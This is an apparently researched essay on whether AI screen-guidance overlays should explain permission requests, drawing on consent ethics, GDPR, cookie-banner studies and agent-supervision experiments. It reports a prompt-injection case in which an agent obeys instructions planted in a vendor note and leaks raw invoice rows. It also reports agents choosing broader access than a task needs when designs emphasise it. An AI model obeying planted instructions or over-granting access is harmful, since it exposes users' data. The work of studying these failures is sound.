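What consent requires also depends on the stakes. A nurse doesn't owe every patient a long account of a blood test's remote risks, and few people think the test needs the same consent as surgery. An alarm app's request to send notifications is like the blood test, while letting a stranger's program read the screen and control the mouse is more like surgery. The first premise is much stronger in the second case.

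Users may also waive their right to an explanation, provided they know explanations are available. Someone who tells the overlay to stop explaining camera requests has made a reasonable choice about their own time, and the overlay should stop explaining them. Bioethicists are warier of blanket waivers, in which a patient accepts whatever the doctor thinks best. A line in an overlay's terms of service saying that the user needs no explanations would be a blanket waiver, and a poor one, because the user can't know at installation which requests will come up. A waiver is easier to accept if the user can reverse it at any time.

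**Do prompts leave users uninformed?** The evidence for the second premise is strong for Android's old permission lists but only suggestive for today's prompts. How well a prompt informs users must also depend on the request. A camera prompt that appears as someone joins a video call is nearly self-explanatory, but the name "accessibility access" gives little idea of how much the permission allows. Prompts probably do "often" leave users uninformed, as the premise claims, but that doesn't justify an explanation at every prompt.

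Overlay makers share responsibility for the approvals their overlays point users to, even if an overlay is only a tool. Similarly, a council that puts up a road sign pointing to an unsafe bridge has done something wrong, even though the sign itself has no duties. Overlay makers also choose what to say besides where to click. If Clicky's answers have room to suggest a more ambitious task, they have room for a sentence about microphone access.

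A better objection is that the user would have pressed "Allow" anyway. Many would, since the button isn't hard to find on most prompts, and someone who wants to set an alarm doesn't need a blue triangle to press it. The overlay contributes more when the switch is deep in the system settings, as it is for accessibility access on a Mac, because a confused user might never have reached it. Research on visual guidance bears on how much pointing changes what people approve. But the third premise requires only that the overlay help, and it clearly does when it leads someone to a switch they couldn't find.

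**Should a helper also inform?** Suppose a man is helping his elderly mother with some paperwork. He points to a line on the last page and says, "Sign here." He knows that the form lets a company take money from her account every month, and he can see that she doesn't. Most people would blame him for not telling her when one sentence would have been enough, even though the company should have told her and she asked only where to sign.

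The example also shows that the son has a duty to explain the permission, even though the company requesting it has the same duty and should bear most of the blame if it says too little. His duty matters most when the company is dishonest, since a scammer won't explain the scam. Even honest developers leave things out. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, ran an automated search of 878 descriptions of cybersecurity "skills", which are packages of instructions that users can add to AI agents. Only about half had wording that indicated what the skill did not cover. The descriptions aren't permission prompts, and the automated count is approximate, but users rely on these descriptions to decide what to run.

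If the son hasn't read the form, he can't tell his mother what it says, and a confident guess might leave her worse off than silence. He might still tell her that he hasn't read it. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the words "cheaply and correctly", and whether AI models can meet the "correctly" condition is a separate question.

The premise also has a gap, because it applies only to someone who helps bring about the approval. An overlay maker could escape the duty by leaving "Allow" unmarked and saying nothing, and the user would then face the prompt without help. A maker who cares about users still has reason to explain, but that reason is the ordinary one of helping people and doesn't come from the four premises.

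### The failure of mandated disclosure

The most serious challenge to the fourth premise is that informing people may not work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed evidence on laws that make lenders, doctors, sellers and others give people standard information before a decision. They concluded that these laws chronically fail because people don't read the information, can't understand it or don't know how to use it. They also describe an "accumulation problem", in which even a clear disclosure has to compete with all the others a person meets. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, went further, writing that disclosure "cannot be fixed" and can do more harm than good.

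The accumulation problem applies to overlays too. Explanations seem almost effortless to the maker, because a model can write one in a second, but each one takes some of the user's attention. If an overlay added a paragraph to every prompt, people would soon learn to ignore the paragraphs, including the one about screen recording.

The rest of the critique applies less well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were attacking rules that have a lawmaker choose one standard set of information for everyone, and they say that information can help. Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. The alarm decision is more like choosing a restaurant than choosing a mortgage, which typically comes with 49 disclosure documents at closing. The decision depends on one or two facts, and the overlay can show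 the ones that fit the request on the screen.

Bubb's *TMI?* (2015), a review of the two authors' later book, accepts much of their evidence but rejects their presumption against disclosure and recommends testing which disclosures work. This seems right for overlays, where the explanation can be much shorter than the documents that failed and software makers can test several versions cheaply. If tests showed that explanations don't improve approval decisions, the fourth premise would be much weaker, because nobody has a duty to give explanations that don't help.

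Ben-Shahar and Schneider also observe that people facing a hard choice mostly want advice, from friends, experts or other customers' ratings, rather than data. An overlay that says "your alarm will work without this" may therefore help a user more than one that explains what the microphone permission covers. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that advice is only as good as the adviser, who must truly be an expert and work for the client. An independent overlay has no obvious stake in whether a clock app gets the microphone, whereas Microsoft has a stake when Copilot guides someone through a request from Microsoft's own software. A plain statement of consequences is safer than advice in that case, since the user can disagree with Microsoft about what to do and still use the facts.

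### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these conditions law. An organisation needs a legal basis to use personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

Article 7 adds duties for whoever relies on that consent. They must be able to prove that the person consented. If they ask in a written document that also covers other matters, the request must stand out and use clear, plain language. They must tell people beforehand that they can withdraw, and make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Anyone judging whether consent was free must give great weight to whether the organisation made a service conditional on data it didn't need. This would count against a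 quiz app that insists on access to contacts.

The law requires less understanding than the philosophers do. Under the GDPR's explanatory recitals, consent is informed only if the person knows at least who is responsible for the data and what it is for. Ma and colleagues point out that organisations must prove that someone consented but mostly don't have to check that the person understood particular terms. A purpose string such as "to stop alarms by voice" could meet much of the legal requirement, even though it omits material facts.

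Articles 4(11) and 7 still apply unchanged, although the EU is revising its data rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes, in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the two sides must then negotiate.

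Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the EU member states' text of the Digital Omnibus would make a website wait four months before asking again for cookie consent that a visitor has refused. That would limit one way of wearing people down, but it applies to cookies, not to an app's requests for microphone access. The text would also keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to White (2026) in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

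The duties in Article 7 fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If the clock app's developer collects voice recordings and relies on consent, the developer is the controller. A tap on "Allow" may not give the developer the consent it needs, because the user has only let the app reach the microphone. The developer may have to ask separately for consent to a particular use of the recordings, or may have a different legal basis.

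The overlay's maker has its own duties for the screenshots it collects. The Omnibus might ease these duties. KIberblick explains that the member states' text would expressly let companies rely on their legitimate interests instead of consent when they use personal data to develop or run an AI system. But the maker doesn't decide what the clock app does with sound from the microphone, so Articles 4(11) and 7 probably give it no duty to explain the clock app's request. An overlay could still weaken the consent that the clock app's developer relies on. If a user pressed "Allow" only because a highlight led them to think the alarm needed the microphone, they could argue that their consent wasn't informed, and the developer might not even know an overlay was running. The GDPR has no specific rule for that situation.

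## How visual guidance can make unsafe approvals easier

An unsafe approval goes against the user's interests or the limits they have set. For example, it may be unsafe to give a clock app microphone access when its alarm works without it. A highlight on "Allow" could lead to more unsafe approvals by drawing the user's eye away from the text of the request and the refusal button. It also spares the user the search for the right control, which might have given them time to reconsider. The user may take the highlight as a recommendation to approve. After following several correct highlights, they may also follow the next one without thinking.

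No published experiment seems to test how an AI highlight affects the permissions people grant. Researchers have measured the effect of making one button more visible or easier to reach, but on cookie banners. The evidence that people treat a highlight as an endorsement, or learn to follow highlights, is indirect. Guidance may also remove a pause before approval, and estimates of how much that pause helps are mostly guesswork.

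### Making one button stand out

A coloured button on a cookie banner resembles a highlight, because it makes one option stand out without changing what either option does. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) tested such buttons in two experiments. In the first, 228 people in the United Kingdom visited eight news websites, supposedly to give their first impressions of the design. Each site displayed a cookie request, and half of the requests had a blue "Agree" button. The colour had no clear effect, but people agreed to 94% of all the requests, which left little room for the colour to increase agreement.

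The second experiment, with 255 people, is more informative because its designs favoured refusal and people agreed only 53% of the time. A blue "Do Not Agree" button still made no notable difference.

*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) found much the same in ordinary browsing. US volunteers installed a browser extension that, for a week, showed them cookie banners in randomly chosen designs. Highlighting an option with colour had minimal effect.

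By contrast, a larger study by Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six banners on 3,947 people in France and found that highlighting the refusal option had a substantial effect. The paper also reviewed three earlier studies of a highlighted "accept" button, none of which had established an effect. In one of these, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), about 79% of German users accepted with the highlight and 72% without it, but that study did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

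So visibility alone probably has a modest effect on a familiar cookie banner, where most people already know which button they usually choose. An overlay's highlight could have a stronger effect because it may move across the screen, the user has asked for it, and people who need an overlay are often unsure what to press.

### Saving effort, and perhaps a pause

Making an option harder to reach has a much larger effect than changing its colour. When Lin hid the "reject" option behind an extra click, rejections fell by 17.8 percentage points on websites that participants visited for the study and by 9.4 points in their own browsing. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 points. Extra steps can also discourage consent. When Graßl and colleagues put "Agree" behind a "Manage options" button, the odds of refusal were about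 two and a half times higher.

Some of the strongest permissions, such as accessibility access on a Mac, take extra steps to grant, and an overlay that leads the user to the switch removes most of that difficulty. If people respond as they do to cookie banners, guidance will increase approvals most for the permissions that can do the most harm. It may have little effect on a phone prompt with two buttons side by side.

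Many of the additional grants would be sensible. A disabled user may depend on a program that needs accessibility access. An experiment would therefore have to count unsafe approvals separately, for example by including some requests that the task doesn't need.

None of these studies shows whether searching for a control also gives people time to think. Someone looking for the accessibility switch might see that the other programs listed there are screen readers and remote-control tools, and wonder why a coupon app is listed with them. Or they might get annoyed and approve the request as soon as they find the switch. Asking people whether they felt in control wouldn't settle this, because in the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues, people felt slightly more in control of their data when the option to refuse was harder to reach.

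### Endorsement and learned following

People often treat a default as a recommendation, and they can read a highlight on "Allow" the same way. But no study seems to have separated this effect from that of making the button easier to notice. A study could show everyone the same blue box around "Allow", telling half the participants that the app drew it and the other half that an independent assistant did. If the second group approved more requests, the difference would come from the assistant's apparent endorsement.

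Learned following differs from habituation. Habituated users pay less attention to a prompt because they have seen many like it, whereas users who have learned to follow trust the highlight even on a prompt they have never seen before. A run of correct highlights shows only that the overlay can find buttons, so it isn't a reason to press the next one.

Research on cookie banners suggests that earlier screens can affect later choices. Bielova and colleagues found that a banner's design influenced what people chose soon afterwards on neutral banners. Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of cookie requests have conditioned people to agree, since only 4% of participants in their first experiment varied their answer between websites. These studies show people carrying over a habit of accepting or refusing, but they don't show how many correct highlights it takes before someone stops checking,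 or whether one bad highlight would restore their caution.

### When people supervise an agent

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the CHI 2026 conference, examined what happens when an AI system chooses the steps and a person watches. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one of 16 manipulative designs, such as ticking a data-sharing box in advance or making an optional account look compulsory.

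The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were general models connected to a browser, while OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use were products built to operate a computer. All six are well behind current models.

All six agents avoided the designs that relied on visual emphasis, emotional appeals, urgency or shaming, though mostly without recognising them. They did worse when avoiding a design took an extra step. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the ticked data-sharing box but didn't untick it. Claude Computer Use avoided ten designs, asked the user about four and fell for two. Operator did best, avoiding 11 and asking about the other five.

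Twenty-two people then completed eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause a recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Letting the recording continue counted as approval. The table shows how often people avoided each manipulation.

| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising | Operator without supervision |
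|---|---|---|---|
| Optional account made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100% | 91% | Avoided |
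| Bait and switch | 70% | 92% | Avoided |
| Details obscured until later | 70% | 100% | Avoided |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | 83% | 100% | Avoided |
| Repeated interruptions | 83% | 100% | Avoided |
| Visual emphasis on one option | 91% | 100% | Avoided |
| False scarcity or popularity | 91% | 100% | Avoided |
| Added steps, too many options, urgency, shaming (four designs) | 100% each | 100% each | Avoided |

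Supervision increased avoidance for ten designs and reduced it for two. The simple average across all 16 rose from 72% to 85%. The paper's count of 14 improved designs includes the four that everyone avoided with or without supervision. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one or two people could account for the smaller differences.

Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. People often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. Operator probably accounts for some of the improvement too, since it had avoided most of the designs on its own.

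The five lowest rates under supervision were all for designs where Operator, when running by itself, had stopped to ask the user. People working alone also found these five the hardest, so supervision may not have caused the failures. But the pattern is a reason not to rely on the user's final click, which gives little protection if the user can't see what is wrong. Three-quarters of the supervisors still accepted an account they didn't need.

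Supervision also narrowed people's attention, even though they avoided more manipulations when supervising. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two checked only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

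A highlight could narrow attention in the same way, because it also presents a single path. At a permission prompt, the user might overlook "Deny" or an option to allow access only once. But people using an overlay look at the real screen and click for themselves, which may keep them more alert. Participants in this study instead had to watch a recording alongside a written plan, and eight described switching back and forth between them.

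Tang and colleagues suggest highlights on the page as a less tiring way to supervise agents. One participant wanted the agent to highlight important terms. A box around the words "all your photos" would draw attention to what the user is deciding, rather than to one answer, as a box around "Allow" does.

### When the highlight repeats the app's own emphasis

An app's design can influence the overlay before the user sees any guidance. The AI model has to choose which option to highlight, and a prominent button may affect its choice.

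*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three AI agents on a purpose-built website. In each task, one option gave exactly the access needed, another gave more, and a third refused access. The researchers changed which option stood out but kept the wording and effects the same. The table shows how often each agent chose exactly the access needed in single-permission tasks.

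| Model | Neutral design | Broad access emphasised | Narrow access emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 40% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72% | 20% | 98% |
| GPT6-Luna | 88% | 64% | 94% |

The agents almost always finished the task when the design emphasised broad access, so a developer who checked only task completion would miss the problem. These agents clicked for themselves, but an overlay's model makes a similar choice when it decides where to point. Suppose an app makes "Share all photos" large and blue, and the model highlights it partly for that reason. The user then sees a seemingly independent assistant recommending the option the app's designers wanted. People may ignore a coloured button, as most of the cookie studies suggest, but they may be less sceptical of an assistant's highlight.

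More capable models may not solve this. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* (2026) found that manipulative designs became more effective as models got larger and did more reasoning. These designs steered agents to bad outcomes in over 70% of tasks, compared with a human average of 31%. However, GPT6-Luna, a commercial model, was the least affected by the emphasis of the three models Wang and colleagues tested, and they did not test the strongest current models.

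Wang and colleagues' remedy is to check the agent's choice without the screenshot. The agent lists the options as text, and a separate call to the model uses only that list to judge which option the task needs. If that judgement differs from the agent's choice, both reconsider. When the website both emphasised and preselected broad access, this check raised the share of correct choices from 12–40% to 96–100%. An overlay could run the same check before drawing a box. The check was much less reliable for tasks that needed two permissions, where Qwen3.5-9B still made mostly wrong choices.

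### How Apple and Google treat pointing

Apple forbids apps from pointing at the "Allow" button when they ask to track a user. An iPhone app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has to ask through a standard alert. The developer may first show a screen explaining the request. Apple's *Accessing private data* says that this screen should have one button, with a label such as "Continue", that opens the alert. The button must not be labeled "Allow", because people might then press the real "Allow" button by accident.

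In its *Privacy* guideline, as of July 2025, Apple also tells developers not to add a visual cue pointing to the alert's "Allow" button. Apple may reject apps that break this rule from the App Store. It bars developers from rewarding users who agree, as AppleInsider reported in April 2021. Apple explains that people sometimes tap quickly to dismiss alerts without reading them.

The ban on visual cues applies to apps that request tracking, not to an independent overlay that puts a box around the same button. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since the app's developer wants a particular answer and the overlay's maker usually doesn't, but people who tap without reading will do so regardless of who added the box.

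Google has a narrower rule for websites. Its *Abusive notifications* page classifies a request to send browser notifications as abusive if a misleading message comes before it, or if users must accept it to reach the site's content. Suppose a website claims that the visitor must press "Allow" to watch a video, and the visitor asks an overlay how to play it. If the overlay highlights "Allow", it helps the website do what Google prohibits, even though the overlay itself has made no false statement.

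In *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* (2024), Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues checked tracking requests in 4,000 iPhone apps against Apple's rules. They found that 59% of the requests misled users, offered incentives, used confusing terms or failed to explain the purpose.

They also ran apps on an iPhone to look for explanatory screens, and found them in 273 apps. On more than 70% of these screens, the developer offered an incentive or made a misleading promise. Visual tricks were much rarer, with 22 apps breaking Apple's visual rules. Nine imitated the request, nine showed an image of the alert, and six annotated the alert; some did more than one of these. Apple's ban may be working, or developers may expect little benefit from visual tricks such as arrows.

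In a survey by the same researchers, 114 iPhone users tried a prototype app with one of five types of wording. They leaned heavily towards refusing to be tracked, whichever wording they saw, though people who saw an incentive were more likely to think that agreeing would bring rewards. But these were stated preferences in a pretend app, and the survey compared wording rather than arrows or boxes. Apple's ban is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't evidence of how much arrows or boxes affect people's choices.

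### Malware and protected prompts

Criminals evidently think visual guidance helps persuade people to approve unsafe requests. Cyble's *OverlayPhantom*, a report from a security company, describes Android malware that poses as a trusted app and shows the victim an interactive tutorial for granting accessibility access. With that access, the malware can watch the screen, perform taps and cover real banking apps with fake login pages. The malware targets more than 180 finance apps in ten countries. The report doesn't include how many victims completed the tutorial, so it can't show how much the guidance helps the attackers.

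Operating systems protect permission prompts from other software. Otherwise, a program could cover a prompt to disguise the request, or press the buttons to approve the request itself. By default, Windows displays administrator prompts on a "secure desktop", a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot read, draw on or control. Android hides most other apps' floating windows while a permission dialogue is open. An iPhone app generally can't draw over other apps or system alerts. macOS gives an overlay with screen-recording access more freedom, but blocks simulated clicks on many privacy prompts.

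These protections also limit legitimate overlays. An overlay can guide a Windows user through downloading and opening an installer, but it normally can't see or mark the administrator prompt that follows. The user then faces the most important decision without help, perhaps after several highlights that encouraged them to continue. The overlay can still explain the likely consequences before the user opens the installer, but it has to predict what the prompt will contain and can't check the publisher's name shown there.

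Accessibility software is partly exempt from the restriction on covering permission prompts, because disabled people need to use those prompts too. On Android, an accessibility service can generally keep its windows visible over a prompt. The maker of a guidance overlay could get around the restriction by asking for accessibility access, but that would give the overlay the same power that malware makers seek and teach users that helpful programs ask for it.

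None of these barriers stops a scammer who talks the victim through the process by phone. Google has therefore begun to treat the call itself as a warning sign. Protections it announced in 2025 block Android users from granting accessibility access during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts. In 2026, Google announced a slower process for installing apps from unverified developers, which includes a one-day wait and a question about whether anyone is coaching the user.

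The operating system is better placed to intervene because an overlay usually can't detect the call. The one-day wait also gives a victim time to call their bank or a relative, which is much more useful than the few seconds of looking for a switch that guidance may remove.

### Pointing towards refusal or narrower access

An overlay can also make safer choices easier. It could highlight an option to share selected photos instead of the whole library, or lead someone to the setting that turns off an old app's location access. Many people would struggle to find that setting. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study thought AI would probably be better than people at finding things in settings.

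The cookie studies offer some support for this. Bielova and colleagues got their substantial effect by highlighting refusal. Extra steps had larger effects, which suggests that an overlay could help people most when a website hides the "reject" button on a second page, because it would remove that obstacle. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested also chose the right access more often when the design emphasised the narrowest sufficient option.

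Steering people towards refusal doesn't necessarily make their decisions more informed. In the second experiment by Graßl and colleagues, preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, but participants across that experiment misremembered 15% of their choices, compared with 3% in the first. Choices in the first experiment were easier to remember because nearly everyone had always agreed, but some people in the second had probably refused without realising it.

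Refusal can also be the wrong choice, as it would be for the alarm's notifications. When a design both emphasised and preselected "Deny", Qwen3.5-9B's task success fell from 92% to 50%. Refusal can also give people false reassurance. Many respondents to Mohamed and colleagues' survey wrongly believed that refusing to be tracked would stop an app from using their email address or location for tracking. The system automatically protects only an advertising identifier.

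Guiding a user to a setting that revokes access is usually safer than guiding them to "Allow", because they can normally turn a permission back on but can't take back data that has been copied. That is a good reason for an overlay to highlight the steps for revoking access more freely than the steps for granting it.

Today's overlays probably lead people to "Allow" more often than to "Deny". People usually ask an overlay how to finish something, and approving the request is often the quickest way to continue. The agents in the study by Tang and colleagues similarly put finishing the task ahead of privacy. An overlay's maker could test for this bias with a set of permission prompts, half of which request access the task doesn't need, and count how often the overlay highlights "Allow" in that half.

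## Whether an explanation of consequences improves approval decisions

Nobody seems to have published a test of consequence explanations in a guidance overlay. The closest evidence comes from experiments on agent approval prompts and on the reasons phone apps give when requesting permissions. The results appear to conflict, partly because researchers have measured four different things.

An overlay that explains the clock app's microphone request might change the grant rate, the share of people who press "Allow". It might improve understanding, so that more people can say correctly what the app will be able to do. It might increase satisfaction, so that people feel better informed or happier with their choice. Or it might improve decision quality, so that people approve when approval serves them and refuse when it doesn't.

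Decision quality matters most to the user, but it is the hardest to measure because researchers have to know the right answer to each request. They also have to measure how often people approve both unsafe requests and harmless ones. An explanation that scared everyone into refusing every request would eliminate unsafe approvals without helping people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

### Four versions of an approval prompt

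*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain and colleagues, gives both figures for agent approval prompts. In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw rows, which the user said not to send.

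The 80 volunteers reviewed requests like this one, with 20 people using each interface. Each person decided whether to approve six harmless requests and six malicious ones.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | Also the precise details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
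| Chronological log | Also the user's original instruction and the agent's recorded steps, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, organised around what approval would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the consequence view showed the user's instruction word for word at the top. It displayed a statement just above the buttons that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. It also highlighted the two recorded steps that supported this statement, and the reviewer could open them. It did not mark the request as breaking the user's rule, so reviewers still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

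People who used the consequence view approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people who used the conventional prompt. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, but general suspicion can't explain most of the improvement, because they were better at telling the two kinds apart. The gap between the approval rates for harmless and unsafe requests was 62 percentage points with the consequence view and 37 with the conventional prompt. People who used the consequence view also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 57.1%).

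Decisions improved, but the median decision took twice as long, and people rated the work as more demanding (43 on a 100-point workload scale, compared with 27).

### More facts or better organisation?

The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 points lower with the consequence view than with the conventional prompt. Most of that difference, 22.5 points, came from giving people more facts. The log and the consequence view contained identical facts, so only the remaining 8.3-point difference between them can be credited to organising those facts around the consequence.

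That second effect is uncertain. There were 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the log and 29 out of 120 with the consequence view, and a few careless reviewers could account for much of the difference. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The estimated 5-point gain in comprehension is just as uncertain. The evidence that the consequence view saved time, about five seconds per decision, is somewhat better, although that interval only just excludes zero.

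The consequence view made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain a chain. Similarly, "this service will be able to read your email" leaves out the risk that a dishonest service may be able to use password-reset links to take over the person's other accounts.

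The larger effect, from adding facts, may come partly from the log reminding reviewers of the rule they were supposed to enforce, rather than from what it told them about the action. Neither of the two barer interfaces displayed the user's original instruction. The reviewers were also deciding for an imaginary user. Someone setting their own alarm already knows what they want, so a reminder in an overlay would probably help them less.

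An overlay also lacks the complete history of the agent's actions that the experiment's statements came from. Those statements were always correct, so the experiment supports explanations that give users true facts they were missing, but it doesn't show that people are better off with an explanation that might be wrong.

Finally, half of the requests were malicious, which gave people a good reason to read every one. Most real permission prompts are harmless, so people are likely to read them less carefully.

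### When any reason will do

Research on purpose strings raises a different worry, that a reason may persuade people whatever it says. The best-known experiment is *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior* (2014), by Tan and colleagues. According to Xu's course slides on the experiment, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of requests that came with a reason and 66% of those without one. The researchers also tested 14 purpose strings for an invented app called Party Planner. People rated the strings differently, but the wording had no significant effect on how many approved.

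If people respond to an overlay's explanations in the same way, adding one to every prompt could increase approvals of both safe and unsafe requests, so a higher approval rate is not evidence that an explanation works. Researchers sometimes treat it as a benefit anyway. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on improving permission explanations, describes explanations as useful for informed decisions and then immediately mentions a 12% increase in permission grants. A developer would welcome that increase, but users benefit only if the additional approvals are good decisions.

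A larger and newer experiment did not find the effect. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from three imaginary apps for wallpaper, local news and ordering rides. Some people saw requests with no reason given. Others saw a detailed reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising.

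The reasons had no measurable effect on how often people refused the wallpaper app's request. The refusal rate was 40.9% with no reason, 43.8% with the detailed reason, 43.9% with the empty one and 42.1% with the one about advertising. Most people had probably not taken the reasons in, since only 32% could identify the last one they had seen moments earlier. But the reasons made no measurable difference even among that 32%.

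Differences between the two experiments might explain why their results conflict. Each participant in the 2014 experiment saw one request with a reason and one without, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. People have also seen many more permission prompts since then, and Berke and Johnson tested only location requests. Both experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect on real phones.

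People in the newer experiment still made fairly sensible choices. Only 2.4% refused location access to the ride app, which needs to know where to send a car, compared with 42.9% for the wallpaper app. Android lets people share a precise or approximate location. Of those who granted access, 91% chose precise for the ride app and 71% chose approximate for the news app. They seem to have relied on their own idea of what each app needed, and the clear choice between two levels of access let them act on it.

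However, 57% gave their location to the wallpaper app, which had no obvious use for it. None of the reasons mentioned that the wallpaper would work without it. Berke and Johnson summarise an earlier study of people's real decisions, which found that a main reason people refuse location access is that they believe the app will work anyway. A statement such as "your alarm will work without this" would give people a fact they already use when they decide, so it may have more effect than a purpose string, but neither experiment tested such a statement.

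Adding a warning doesn't seem to be enough to improve people's decisions. Benton, Camp and Garg found in *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests* that Android's permission requests were ineffective even with an extra text warning, whereas an app's download count strongly affected whether people installed it. People choosing an app apparently prefer a simple sign of what others have done to a description of the risk. An overlay's highlight on "Allow" is also a simple sign, and it could easily outweigh a written explanation beside it.

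### Feeling informed

Satisfaction can be even more misleading than the grant rate. *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) reports a study in which 960 people from 31 countries each responded to four permission requests with different wording, then rated how informed, satisfied and in control they felt.

One version added the guarantee "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone." This raised the odds of approval by 43% and made people feel better informed and more in control, although they had no evidence that the guarantee was true. A reminder that they could change the permission later raised the odds by 28%. Naming the specific feature that needed the permission made people feel better informed and slightly more satisfied, but it did not significantly change how many approved.

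A sentence telling people to see the privacy policy on the developer's website also made them feel slightly better informed, even though it contained no information about the permission. People may have assumed that they could look up the policy in real life, but they hadn't read it when they gave their ratings.

People who granted a permission also reported feeling more informed than people who refused, but less satisfied and less in control. A developer who judged an overlay by asking users "Did you feel informed?" might therefore favour whichever wording got more people to press "Allow".

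Elbitar and colleagues recommend guarantees only when they are true, and note that a dishonest developer could exploit the same wording. An overlay that repeats a developer's guarantee would make this problem worse, because the user may think the overlay has checked it. "The developer says recordings stay on your phone" is safer than "recordings stay on your phone", although a user in a hurry may not notice the difference.

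### Overreliance and false confidence

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. At a permission prompt, this overreliance would mean approving an unsafe request because the overlay's explanation made it seem harmless.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. If checking is still as hard as doing the task alone, people have little reason to check, and the explanation mostly makes the answer look more credible.

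Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, show how a helpful interface can have mixed results. They asked people to judge whether answers from Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent, were correct. The standard interface listed everything the agent had done. A new one also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text or screenshot.

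Twelve employees of a large technology company judged four answers with each interface. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But their overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

Participants' confidence rose most when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The green ticks are a likely cause because they reflected the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the user saw a tick.

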